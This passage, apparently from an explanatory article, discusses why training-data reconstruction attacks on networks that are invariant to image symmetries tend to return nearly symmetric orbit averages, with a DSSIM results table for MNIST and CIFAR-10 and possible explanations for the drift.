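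The propositions establish that a search can't lose a symmetry it starts with, but random noise has none, so they don't explain why a search from noise should drift towards symmetric images. If the objective is smooth and the steps are small enough, two different images never lead to the same next image. A search that starts without a symmetry can therefore approach one but never reach it exactly.

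### What the attacks returned

In practice, both attacks often drifted to nearly symmetric images. Elbaz and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10 to 200 MNIST images, and other networks to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. For KKT-based reconstruction on digits, they compared each result with many mixtures of a training image's transformed versions, and most results were closest to the equal mixture, the orbit average.

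The table gives the average DSSIM, where 0 means identical and 0.5 means no structural similarity. The researchers tried every transformation when matching, so a perfect mirror image would score 0.

| Data | Versions per image | Training images | Activation maximisation | KKT-based | KKT-based with symmetry breaking | KKT-based with deep image prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 50 | 0.482 | 0.464 | 0.429 | 0.285 |
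| MNIST | 2 | 100 | 0.484 | 0.467 | 0.450 | 0.271 |
| MNIST | 8 | 50 | 0.490 | 0.471 | 0.465 | 0.314 |
| MNIST | 8 | 100 | 0.494 | 0.471 | 0.469 | 0.323 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 50 | 0.446 | 0.346 | 0.369 | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 100 | 0.463 | 0.371 | 0.370 | not reported |

KKT-based reconstruction did better than activation maximisation in every row. On digits the advantage was tiny and both methods nearly failed, but the gap was clearer on CIFAR-10. Results generally got worse with larger training sets and larger sets of transformations.

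The symmetry-breaking method regularly mixes the current image with the asymmetric part of an earlier one, which is that earlier image minus its orbit average. For the two-pixel image (1.2, 0.8), the orbit average is (1, 1), so the asymmetric part is (0.2, −0.2). The method improved the results slightly on digits but worsened them for 50 CIFAR-10 images.

The deep image prior helped far more, and the reconstructed digits were visibly asymmetric. But the scores overstate how much breaking the symmetry helped. An exact orbit average of a digit would still have the digit's black background, so its error should presumably be well below 0.46. Much of the original error must therefore have been noise, which the prior also removes. In Wen and colleagues' tests, smoothing alone also raised the SSIM of poor reconstructions.

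Elbaz and colleagues also didn't report activation maximisation with this prior, so 0.285 against 0.482 isn't a fair comparison of the two principles. The closest evidence is from Oz and colleagues, who searched over images with a deep image prior and still got only pictures loosely related to the class.

### Possible reasons for the drift

Elbaz and colleagues believe the second proposition plays a significant role, but say it is "still unclear" why the standard methods fail. Part of the reason may be that their activation maximisation started from faint noise, which is close to a blank image, and a blank image has every symmetry. If the network responds smoothly near a blank image, the gradient there is almost symmetric, so the first steps add mostly symmetric content. Starting from strongly asymmetric images would test this explanation.

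For the KKT-based method, another possible reason comes from the merging argument of Refael and colleagues. An image and its mirror image contribute the same gradient to the equation. If they also activate the same neurons in the underlying network f̃, their average contributes that gradient too and can replace the training image without error. A photograph and its mirror image rarely activate exactly the same neurons, so this argument can explain at most an approximate drift toward the average.

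An orbit average differs from a class prototype because it comes from one training image. Someone who recovered the average exactly would know the sum of every mirrored pair of pixels, and could perhaps work out the picture. Averaging over more transformations removes more information about the image. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, of which 392 can vary freely if the image is left-right symmetric, and 105 if it has all eight symmetries.

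Elbaz and colleagues tested at most eight transformations and left other kinds of data, including graphs and point clouds, for later work. A point cloud describes an object by a list of points on its surface, and networks for point clouds usually ignore the order of the list. Averaging over every possible order moves each point to the centre of the object, so a search that drifted to this orbit average would return a single dot.
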